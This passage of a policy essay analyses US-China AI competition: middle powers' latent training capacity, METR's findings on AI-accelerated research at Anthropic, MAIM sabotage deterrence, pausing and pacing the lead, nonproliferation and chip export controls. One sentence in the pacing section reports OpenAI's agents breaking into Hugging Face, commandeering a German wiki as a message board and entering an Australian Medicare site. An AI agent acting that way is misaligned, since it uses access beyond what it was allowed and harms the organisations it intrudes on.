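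Mobilising the chips would also take them away from their current users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. An Epoch AI researcher thought that tying up so many for months would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them for customers and experiments. A latent state would face the same choice just after losing its foreign models, when it would need its chips to run substitutes.

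### Should middle powers want it?

Middle powers, meaning countries that are rich or technically advanced but cannot match the United States or China, have limited access to compute. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. The Tony Blair Institute says the two countries control more than 90% of AI data-centre capacity. The figures may differ because American companies own some data centres in other countries.

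The best argument for latency is that it costs far less than building frontier models. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build them jointly, according to Tom Reed's write-up of an interview with him. The chips in the calculation above would cost about a hundredth of that. The engineers who would adapt models in a crisis could also adapt them for European hospitals and tax offices in the meantime. ECFR's *Capability club* similarly recommends that the EU share costs with countries such as Japan, Canada and India, but for frontier development, including approaches that the leaders have neglected.

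Leicht (2026) explains in *The Moonshot* why a cheap, good-enough model might be worthless. If frontier models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and Washington cannot be relied on to share them, then a country needs its own, and anything less is "sovereignty theatre". Leicht doesn't fully accept either premise, and still considers access deals and mutual dependence the best hope, but he thinks the evidence for both premises is growing.

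The other objection is that training is the wrong ability to preserve. A bomb can deter without being fired, but an AI model does nothing for a country until people there use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. A government that buys good models and learns to use them may gain more than one that could build a mediocre model in five months. Leicht accordingly argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should import frontier systems. Pruet and colleagues propose a measure that suits this view, "National Inference Compute", which is the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality.

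Countries that import AI still risk another cut-off, so some proposals try to make access harder to withdraw. *Europe 2031*, a scenario by investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff, recommends a huge expansion of compute for running models, in partnership with American cloud companies and in return for guaranteed access. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, objects that this would deepen Europe's dependence on three American companies, and that the scenario ignores the cost of acting on its assumptions if they prove wrong. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that a country could instead specialise in one or two parts of the AI supply chain and trade them for long-term access. It could also deliberately align itself with Washington or Beijing, which Chatham House thinks would suit many middle powers best.

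The value of latency depends mostly on what Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a country can download a nearly equivalent model, and being able to train one adds little. If it is large, a latent state's model would be useful only for work that doesn't need the frontier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* notes that many governments haven't worked out which of their uses need it. The ability to train is mainly useful in a middle case, where developers have stopped publishing weights but models somewhat behind the frontier are still useful. That could happen, but it gives a country only a limited reason to keep 100,000 chips ready.

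The other parts of Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan are useful in more situations. Having chips at home and officials who can switch models quickly would help in a two-week interruption as well as a permanent one. To gain leverage over Washington, Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend controlling an essential part of the supply chain, which they consider valuable in almost every future. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, which makes almost all of the world's most advanced chip-printing machines. Unlike a threat to train a second-best model, a threat to withhold those machines could hurt the United States.

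## What can a leader do with a lead of months?

The United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI by most public estimates, and Americans disagree about how to use that lead. Some want to extend it and turn it into military and political power, while others would give up part of it to make AI safer.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the starkest case for keeping a lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and warned that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the world and control their own citizens completely. He thought China could compete once its leaders took the prospect seriously, unless American laboratories greatly improved their security.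 He also wanted a lead because he thought that in a tight race each side would drop its safety precautions for fear of the other.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a more diplomatic strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, keep chips from adversaries and build powerful AI first. Backed by its military superiority, it would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would have less to gain from holding out. Amodei thought even a temporary advantage might be enough to start this process.

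Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting American AI abroad. If an American company then made a leap in 2028 like the one Mythos Preview made in April 2026, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the military effects to come quickly, because a government could field a new targeting or hacking capability "in weeks, not years".

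Anthropic also worries that a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would rush out their models and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It thinks Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of last year. Anthropic therefore hopes to talk to Chinese experts about AI safety, and expects the talks to go best when America is far ahead. There is reason to doubt this, since the Soviet Union refused the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only America had the bomb.

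The paper is much clearer about the length of the lead (*L*) than about the time the leader needs (*T*). Anthropic wants democracies to have time to set the rules for AI, but doesn't estimate how much they would need. Its best example of a quick gain is a modest one from Firefox, whose developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those repairs will still be useful after a rival has an equally good model, so a lead of a month or two can produce a lasting gain if the job is short enough.

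Both men have money at stake. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that bets on AI, and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is better read as a goal than a forecast.

### How a small lead could grow

An AI model, unlike an atomic bomb, might help its owner design the next one, because much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI can do a good part of this, the company with the best model should make its next model sooner, and that model should help even more with the one after it. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which AI systems build their successors without human help.

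Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. Interviews with AI researchers produced estimates that progress could become two to 20 times as fast, and Davidson thinks even larger jumps are possible.

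If he is right, a lead of a few months would matter far more than it did for the bomb, since the leader would enter the fast period first and have more chips to run the copies on. Anthropic argues that a company with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods, which let it do more with the compute it has. The chip gap seems to be widening. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The AI Futures Project expects the critical period to come in 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still catching up.

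Until recently, there was little evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, because companies kept most of the relevant data private. Anthropic then let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spend 11 weeks looking at confidential data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores included those of three unreleased models.

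METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If that is a share of the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

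One reason for caution is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Another is that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them because publishing the details could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

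Benchmarks may also exaggerate the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. In METR's figures, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the scores rose only about twice as fast. Either they overestimate their productivity, as people often do, or the extra work is limited by something else, such as the compute needed for experiments.

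Human researchers were still in control, and METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. But the speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic has set itself a warning line at two years of progress in one, and said in August that its models had not reached it. METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models had already done so, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

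*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports no consensus among experts on whether AI research will speed up or level off. It also warns that new data may not settle the question, because people with different theories of how research works will interpret it differently.

### Whether the lead is growing now

METR measured only one company's speed, but the size of a lead also depends on the follower's speed. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead and begins to progress at 1.9 times the old pace. The table shows the capability gap and the backward-looking lag a year later for three follower speeds. The gap is measured in months of progress at the old pace.

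| Follower's speed (old pace = 1) | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag, in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8 | 9.4 |
| 1.45 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| 1.9 | 7 | 3.7 |

If both sides speed up equally, the lag in months falls by almost half while the gap in capability stays the same, because the leader passed the rival's current level more recently. The middle row is the most interesting because researchers still find a lag of about six and a half months. If the American frontier really has moved 1.9 times as fast for a year, and the lag has shrunk only from seven months to six and a half, the gap in capability would have grown by about three-quarters.

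That condition is far from certain. The estimates of the lag use public models, while METR's figure depends partly on internal ones. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that nothing has changed except for one jump at Mythos Preview. If so, the steady lag means a steady gap, at least in the models that customers can use.

A steady lag might also mean that the followers have sped up as well, since their engineers can program with American models. Anthropic counts this as one of the ways Chinese laboratories keep up. The feedback that is supposed to lengthen the lead may therefore help the followers too, unless the leader keeps its best models to itself and gives up the revenue from selling them.

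### Why a lead may buy less than it did in 1945

During the American monopoly, no country could answer an atomic attack in kind. China and Russia could do so today, and a better AI model does not remove their missiles. In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that even very advanced AI would make a disarming attack safe. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's mobile launchers and submarines at about the same time, stop the rival's leaders from ordering retaliation, or intercept almost all the missiles that survived. AI could help with each task, but a few missed warheads could still destroy cities, and the rival could respond with decoys, more missiles or better-hidden submarines.

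Winter-Levy and Lalwani's objection applies most directly to Aschenbrenner's decisive advantage. Amodei's coalition could still benefit from economic strength and better conventional weapons, but it would find it much harder to force rivals to accept its terms.

Anthropic's "weeks, not years" claim is plausible for hacking, where the model and its target are both already on computer networks. It is much less plausible for a new generation of drones, because factories have to build them and soldiers have to learn to use them. The United States had the same trouble turning a lead into usable strength after 1945, when it had a nuclear monopoly but only a handful of bombs. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its less favorable scenario for 2028, in which China's models are slightly worse but China gains more from them because its companies and army adopt them faster.

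On the other hand, using AI widely takes compute, and America has far more of it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander describes competition at three levels: compute, models and applications. A country can be ten times ahead in compute and only months ahead in models. The compute lead probably matters more in a long contest, since it doesn't disappear when a rival releases a good model.

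The follower also soon has whatever the leader has today. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, replied that it "won't take that long". How much this hurts the leader depends on how the models are used. A model that can break into an undefended hospital's network is dangerous however good the best American model is by then. But when an attacker's model is up against a defender's, the leader may keep an advantage as long as its own models keep improving.

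Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, questions whether there is a single lead. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he points out that some tasks need a strong model that people can run on their own computers without the developer's permission. Chinese models are often the best choice for these tasks, and sometimes the only one. A government that wants the world to build on its technology might care more about leading in these tasks than about scoring a few points higher on a mathematics test.

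### Sabotage as a reply

A rival that believes the leader could gain a decisive advantage has a reason to prevent it. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

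A government that saw a rival approaching dominance could start by spying on the rival's AI project, then secretly spoil its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres or the power stations that supply them. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of such attacks already deters both sides to some extent, and that governments should make it more reliable by agreeing on what would trigger an attack and building data centres away from cities. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would detect it and have strong reason to sabotage it.

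Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation, which a country can carry out with hidden weapons even after a surprise attack. MAIM relies on sabotaging a rival's AI project before it succeeds, so the saboteur has to notice the project in time and the sabotage has to work.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments cannot see a rival's progress clearly enough and cannot be confident that sabotage would work. METR's experience supports the first point. Its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation and could still say only that progress was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, unless it had an excellent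 spy.

The second point is less clear. Model weights are files, so a company that loses a data centre can restore them from a copy, and the United States has many data centres. But a saboteur might not have to destroy much. If the leader is seven months ahead, a delay of seven months removes the lead, and even the fastest builders need about four to 12 months to put up a large new site. A threat can also deter even if it might fail, since someone planning a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars might well hesitate over a 20% chance of losing it.

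The nuclear record suggests that governments attack a rival's programme when they don't expect serious retaliation. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's plants, but the United States rejected a preventive war against the Soviet Union even before the Soviets had many bombs. China is unlikely to bomb data centres in Texas because the United States might retaliate. Cyberattacks and sabotage by recruited insiders are much more likely. They are also harder to distinguish from ordinary failures, so the leader could lose part of its lead without ever being sure that it had been attacked.

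### Spending the lead on safety

In September 2026, four months after Anthropic had asked for a longer lead, Amodei called on all the leading laboratories to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, The Indian Express reports. The two requests are compatible if a lead is partly meant to give the leader time to slow down for safety work.

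Parrack, who works at Forethought, asks whether the United States can pace AI development without too much harm to its security. He uses "pacing" to mean deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they go on selling and using AI. He takes the safety benefits as given and doesn't assess them.

Parrack first argues that slowing down might lose almost no time, because recklessness also wastes time. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and entered a Medicare statistics site in Australia. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. A steadier pace might have avoided these episodes, but Parrack cannot show that it would have,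 and a company that ran into trouble at full speed might run into the same trouble later.

Parrack's main argument is based on his estimate that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a comparable Chinese one, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. (METR's 1.9 is a separate figure that compares Anthropic with its own past.) The speed-up is smaller than the compute advantage because research does not divide fully into parallel tasks. Parrack's numbers imply that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory could therefore use up its lead, then match the Chinese laboratory's speed with about 29% of its chips and use the other 71% for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, it would pull ahead again.

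Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not, which seems to be the most serious weakness of the argument. The AI Futures Project estimates that China's total compute in 2025 was about as large as Google's alone. A single Chinese project using most of it would have no compute disadvantage against any one American company, and the 9-to-1 national ratio would help only if the American companies also cooperated. Export controls could also weaken while the United States was slowing down.

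ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by comparing Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to face less wind, which it calls drafting. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind with drafting and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. If the leader slows down, the followers benefit less from drafting. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter post from August 2026, similarly argues that open models in general would probably advance more slowly if American companies coordinated a slower pace.

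Contributors to the forum LessWrong have accordingly argued that today's lag is the wrong number to look at, and that the lag under a slowdown is what matters. A simple formula shows the difference. If the leader stops improving its models for *p* months, then

lead after the pause = *L* − *p*(1 − *d*)

where *L* is the lead at the start and *d* is the share of the follower's progress that it draws from the leader's new work. At *d* = 0, the follower would advance just as fast alone, and each month of pause costs a month of lead. At *d* = 1, the follower stops when the leader does. The lead reaches zero when *p* = *L*/(1 − *d*). For a lead of seven months:

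| *d* | Lead after a six-month pause | Pause that uses up the whole lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 7 months | none |

Adding the two months for which ChinaTalk thinks American companies hold back their models would raise each figure in the middle column by two.

Nobody has measured *d*, which describes how fast the follower would move if the leader stopped. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers half of a 13-month lead, but that describes how far behind the follower is. It implies a *d* of 0.5 only if copying always recovers half the distance between what the follower could do alone and what the leader can do. Each month of the follower's own progress would then leave it half a month less to gain by copying. If copying instead gives a fixed head start of six and a half months, the follower would continue at full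 speed until it caught up with the leader, and *d* would be 0 until then.

The first assumption seems more realistic, because a follower has less to learn from a leader it is about to catch. In Gan's simulation, a follower six months behind took 12 months to catch a halted leader, which also gives an average *d* of 0.5. But the follower caught up faster once it had spent a year or two accumulating chips, so *d* fell during the pause. A long pause is therefore probably riskier than the formula suggests, while a short one may be less risky, because the follower needs months to absorb what the leader has already released.

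Pacing uses up the lead more slowly than a pause. If the leader runs at a fraction *s* of its full speed, it loses (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) months of lead each month, so a year at half speed uses up as much lead as a six-month pause. This matters for jobs that take a long time. The task force working on SL5, the level of security meant to stop the most capable states, hopes to make it available by mid-2028, about 18 months from the end of 2026. With *d* at 0.5, a pause of that length would use up nine months of lead, more than the leader has. Running at half speed would use up four and a half months and leave two and a half. Companies can also improve their security without slowing down, though Parrack thinks slowing would give them more time to do it.

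Companies could also use less compute. Under the Institute for Progress's formula, American laboratories would eventually lose about three and a quarter months of their lead each time they halved their compute. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

ChinaTalk distinguishes this from delaying the release of finished models, which does not slow the leader's own research. If companies kept new models to themselves for six extra months of testing and *d* were 0.5, the best Chinese model would gain three months on the best public American one but fall three months further behind the best internal one. ChinaTalk therefore thinks delays would preserve the true gap or even widen it. Customers would wait longer, and the companies would lose revenue. The best models would also spend longer available only to their developers' own staff,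 who would be using them to build the next ones.

### Does every month count?

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until May 2026, holds the opposing view. He said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports his warning that overregulation could lose the United States that lead. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development.

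In the formula's terms, Sacks assumes that *d* is close to zero and that small differences in the lead have large consequences. The first assumption has some support. Webster insists that Chinese models contain real innovation and are not good only because of distillation. ChinaTalk grants that Chinese companies have made important innovations, especially in efficiency, but says American companies have made far more. The second assumption depends on the self-improvement argument. If progress is about to accelerate sharply, losing three months now could be very damaging, and METR's findings are a better reason to agree with Sacks than any he has given.

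His position is more flexible than the slogan. When Amodei called for pacing, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He thought they had good business reasons to trade some power for reliability, given what a damaging cyberattack by their products could cost them. He objects to regulation, and suspects the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. But America would lose about as many months from a voluntary slowdown by the two leading companies as from a compulsory one.

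80,000 Hours notes that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales abroad while at the White House, and that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies. Sacks says ethics officials approved this. Leaving motives aside, the two policies fit together poorly. By the Institute for Progress's formula, chip sales that halved the American advantage in compute from 16-fold to 8-fold would shorten the lead by about three and a quarter months, slightly more than a six-month pause would with *d* at 0.5.

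The clearest test would be for the leading American companies to pause together for six months. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate on private tests, Sacks would be right about *d*. We can't learn much from OpenAI's pauses in 2026, because they were short and the other companies carried on. The curbs on distillation and chip rental from the autumn are a partial substitute for this test. A nine-month lag, which Tom's Hardware projects, would be consistent with a fairly high *d*, but China's chip shortage could also cause it.

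Another clue will be when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview, which one forecast expects in March 2027. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model, so rivals had little chance to distil it directly. A Chinese company that matched it on schedule would probably have done much of the work itself, although it could also have learned from GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in hacking that month. A Chinese model that clearly beat American models on private tests would be stronger evidence, because a company can't overtake a leader only by copying it.

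Researchers would need to repeat METR's measurement at other companies, preferably including a Chinese one, to find out whether a lead can grow by itself. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis. If the leader has sped up and the followers haven't, a few months given up now may be hard to win back. If they have all sped up together, the leader can risk giving up more of its lead, though everyone will have less time to make the resulting models safe.

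## Can dangerous AI capabilities be kept from spreading?

To keep a capability from spreading, a government has to stop everyone behind the leader from getting it, including small groups that could never train a frontier model themselves.

Governments have limited the spread of a dangerous capability once before, with nuclear weapons, and did better than they expected. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might get nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. According to Asterisk, Kennedy warned in public a month later that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. By the end of 1973 only two of McNamara's eight, China and Israel, had the bomb. India tested one the next year. South Africa later built six and dismantled them, and the other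 four countries never built any.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

The scarcity of fissile material explains why the bomb spread slowly, and probably why no terrorist group has built one. It doesn't explain why most of the countries that built enrichment or reprocessing plants never built weapons. Bombs were also becoming easier to build. McNamara's study forecast that the cost of a bomb would fall by a factor of two to five, and the United States was giving other countries civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme.

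Nuclear inspection was weak at first. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, but France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan all stayed out. After India's test in 1974, exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under inspection. Inspectors still looked mainly at what governments chose to declare, and they did not discover until the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly separated plutonium and that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call the agency's record extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq, which seems too generous. Inspection may have done more to reassure the neighbours of honest countries, who then had less reason to want a bomb, than to stop determined cheats.

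Germany, Japan and Australia, the three countries on McNamara's list with American defence treaties, never built a bomb. Of the five without such a treaty, all but Sweden built one. The United States offered its protection partly in exchange for allies giving up their nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed those of its own allies. But eight countries are a small sample, and Britain and France built bombs inside the same alliance that protected Germany.

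Carl Robichaud, who wrote the Asterisk essay, argues that the bomb spread so little mainly because few governments wanted it. Even a poor country could get the bomb if its leaders were willing to accept the burden, and Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did. Most governments decided that it wasn't worth it. A bomb is good for little except deterring an attack, and the horror of Hiroshima made it hard to imagine using one. The other causes worked partly by reducing demand, because protection made a bomb less necessary and sanctions made it more expensive.

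If Robichaud is right that limited demand did the most to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, the most important factor in that record is also the hardest for AI policy to copy. Governments can guard chips and send inspectors to data centres, but people want capable AI models for ordinary work, and no treaty will change that.

### The case for an AI version

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It also proposes a nonproliferation policy aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, with licences for each sale and features in the chips that reveal their location. Developers would secure their model weights against theft and verify customers' identities before giving them access to sensitive capabilities.

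They think rival powers can cooperate on this, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants a terrorist to have an engineered virus. The 1960s offer some support. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons even while aiming missiles at each other, and their cooperation led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds that only two kinds of multilateral arrangement have a strong record for powerful military technologies: arms control with verification, and "non-proliferation+", which combines nonproliferation with norms about how the countries that have the technology may use it.

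The argument from shared interest is strongest for narrow capabilities that few governments want for themselves. Most states have renounced biological weapons, so a model's skill at designing pathogens is something like nuclear weapons in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, or even easier to give up. The argument is weaker for hacking, because the great powers hack each other every day. Also, both superpowers in 1968 were trying to keep their weapons to themselves, whereas China's leading AI developers publish their models. If China stopped publishing the most dangerous models, that would probably do more for nonproliferation than any American rule about chips.

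### The case against

Horowitz and Kahn object that an export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They accept that chips come closest to meeting that condition. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and mostly following designs from the American company Nvidia. But smugglers have moved advanced chips to China on a large scale, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to learn to make their own. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

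They also argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while a model's value rises gradually with its performance. If an open model a few months old is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling a small set of companies or machines wouldn't stop the harmful uses.

Afina and Lewis add that inspectors can expose secret nuclear work by finding tiny traces of plutonium or enriched uranium, but software leaves nothing comparable. Both pairs would rather regulate AI as a product, and they cite the US Food and Drug Administration as one model. Afina and Lewis also wrote in 2023 that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. That claim holds up less well than their others now that models can carry out long simulated attacks on company networks unaided, although these tests are evidence of a risk of serious harm, not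 of human extinction.

The objections are convincing against a regime meant to last for decades but weaker against a temporary one. Horowitz and Kahn grant that export controls can give the country imposing them "a window of time before competitors catch up".

### What the chip controls have done

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the strictness of those restrictions several times. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, started judging applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. BIS (2026) set limits on speed and memory bandwidth that allowed the H200 but excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Shipments to China also could not exceed half the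 number sold to customers in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

Few of the chips reached mainland China at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal". Beijing was also holding the chips back because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them could repeat Grok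 4's training in about five months, and the stock in Hong Kong was about six times that size.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, which he said was probably many years behind in making its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The chips waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing's import limits were a major reason for the halt.

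Smuggling is harder to measure. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all built their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the ban has failed to keep those chips from the companies it targeted, but the companies could have rented time on machines in Malaysia or Indonesia instead of importing chips.

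China now rents a large part of its AI computing capacity. The Institute for Progress expects renting to provide a quarter of that capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, Singh reports. In May BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a licence to obtain advanced chips (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026), but this did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres owned by others.

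Under a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 16 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS may punish countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

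BIS defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". For one chip, this is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the speed assumed earlier for chips in a long training run, 760 H100s would need more than 50 years to repeat Grok 4's training and about five months to repeat R1's. The rule therefore allows running models and training modest ones but prevents frontier training. Splitting a large run among several small data centres would not do much to get around the limit because, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that share their work over a network count as one.

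The Institute for Progress's formula gives a rough idea of how much the rule could slow China down. Losing a quarter of its compute would raise the American advantage by a third, and

3.25 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 1.3 months

so the average lag would eventually grow by about six weeks. A company that rented half its compute would lose three and a quarter months. Moonshot seems to be the most exposed, because it trains on rented computing power and prefers foreign providers. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, it expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to 12 or more if it loses foreign access entirely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until the middle of 2027.

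Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November, but has delayed it. The delay began before the rule could have caused it, and one of Reuters' sources blamed it partly on American safeguards against distillation. The same source said the rule could push the release into early 2027 or later. All of this comes from anonymous sources. In the meantime, Z.ai has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models three or four times its size.

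Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expects the two pressures to work at different speeds, with obstacles to distillation slowing the frequent updates that depend on later stages of training, and the loss of rented chips affecting the large initial runs behind a new flagship model. He told Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term.

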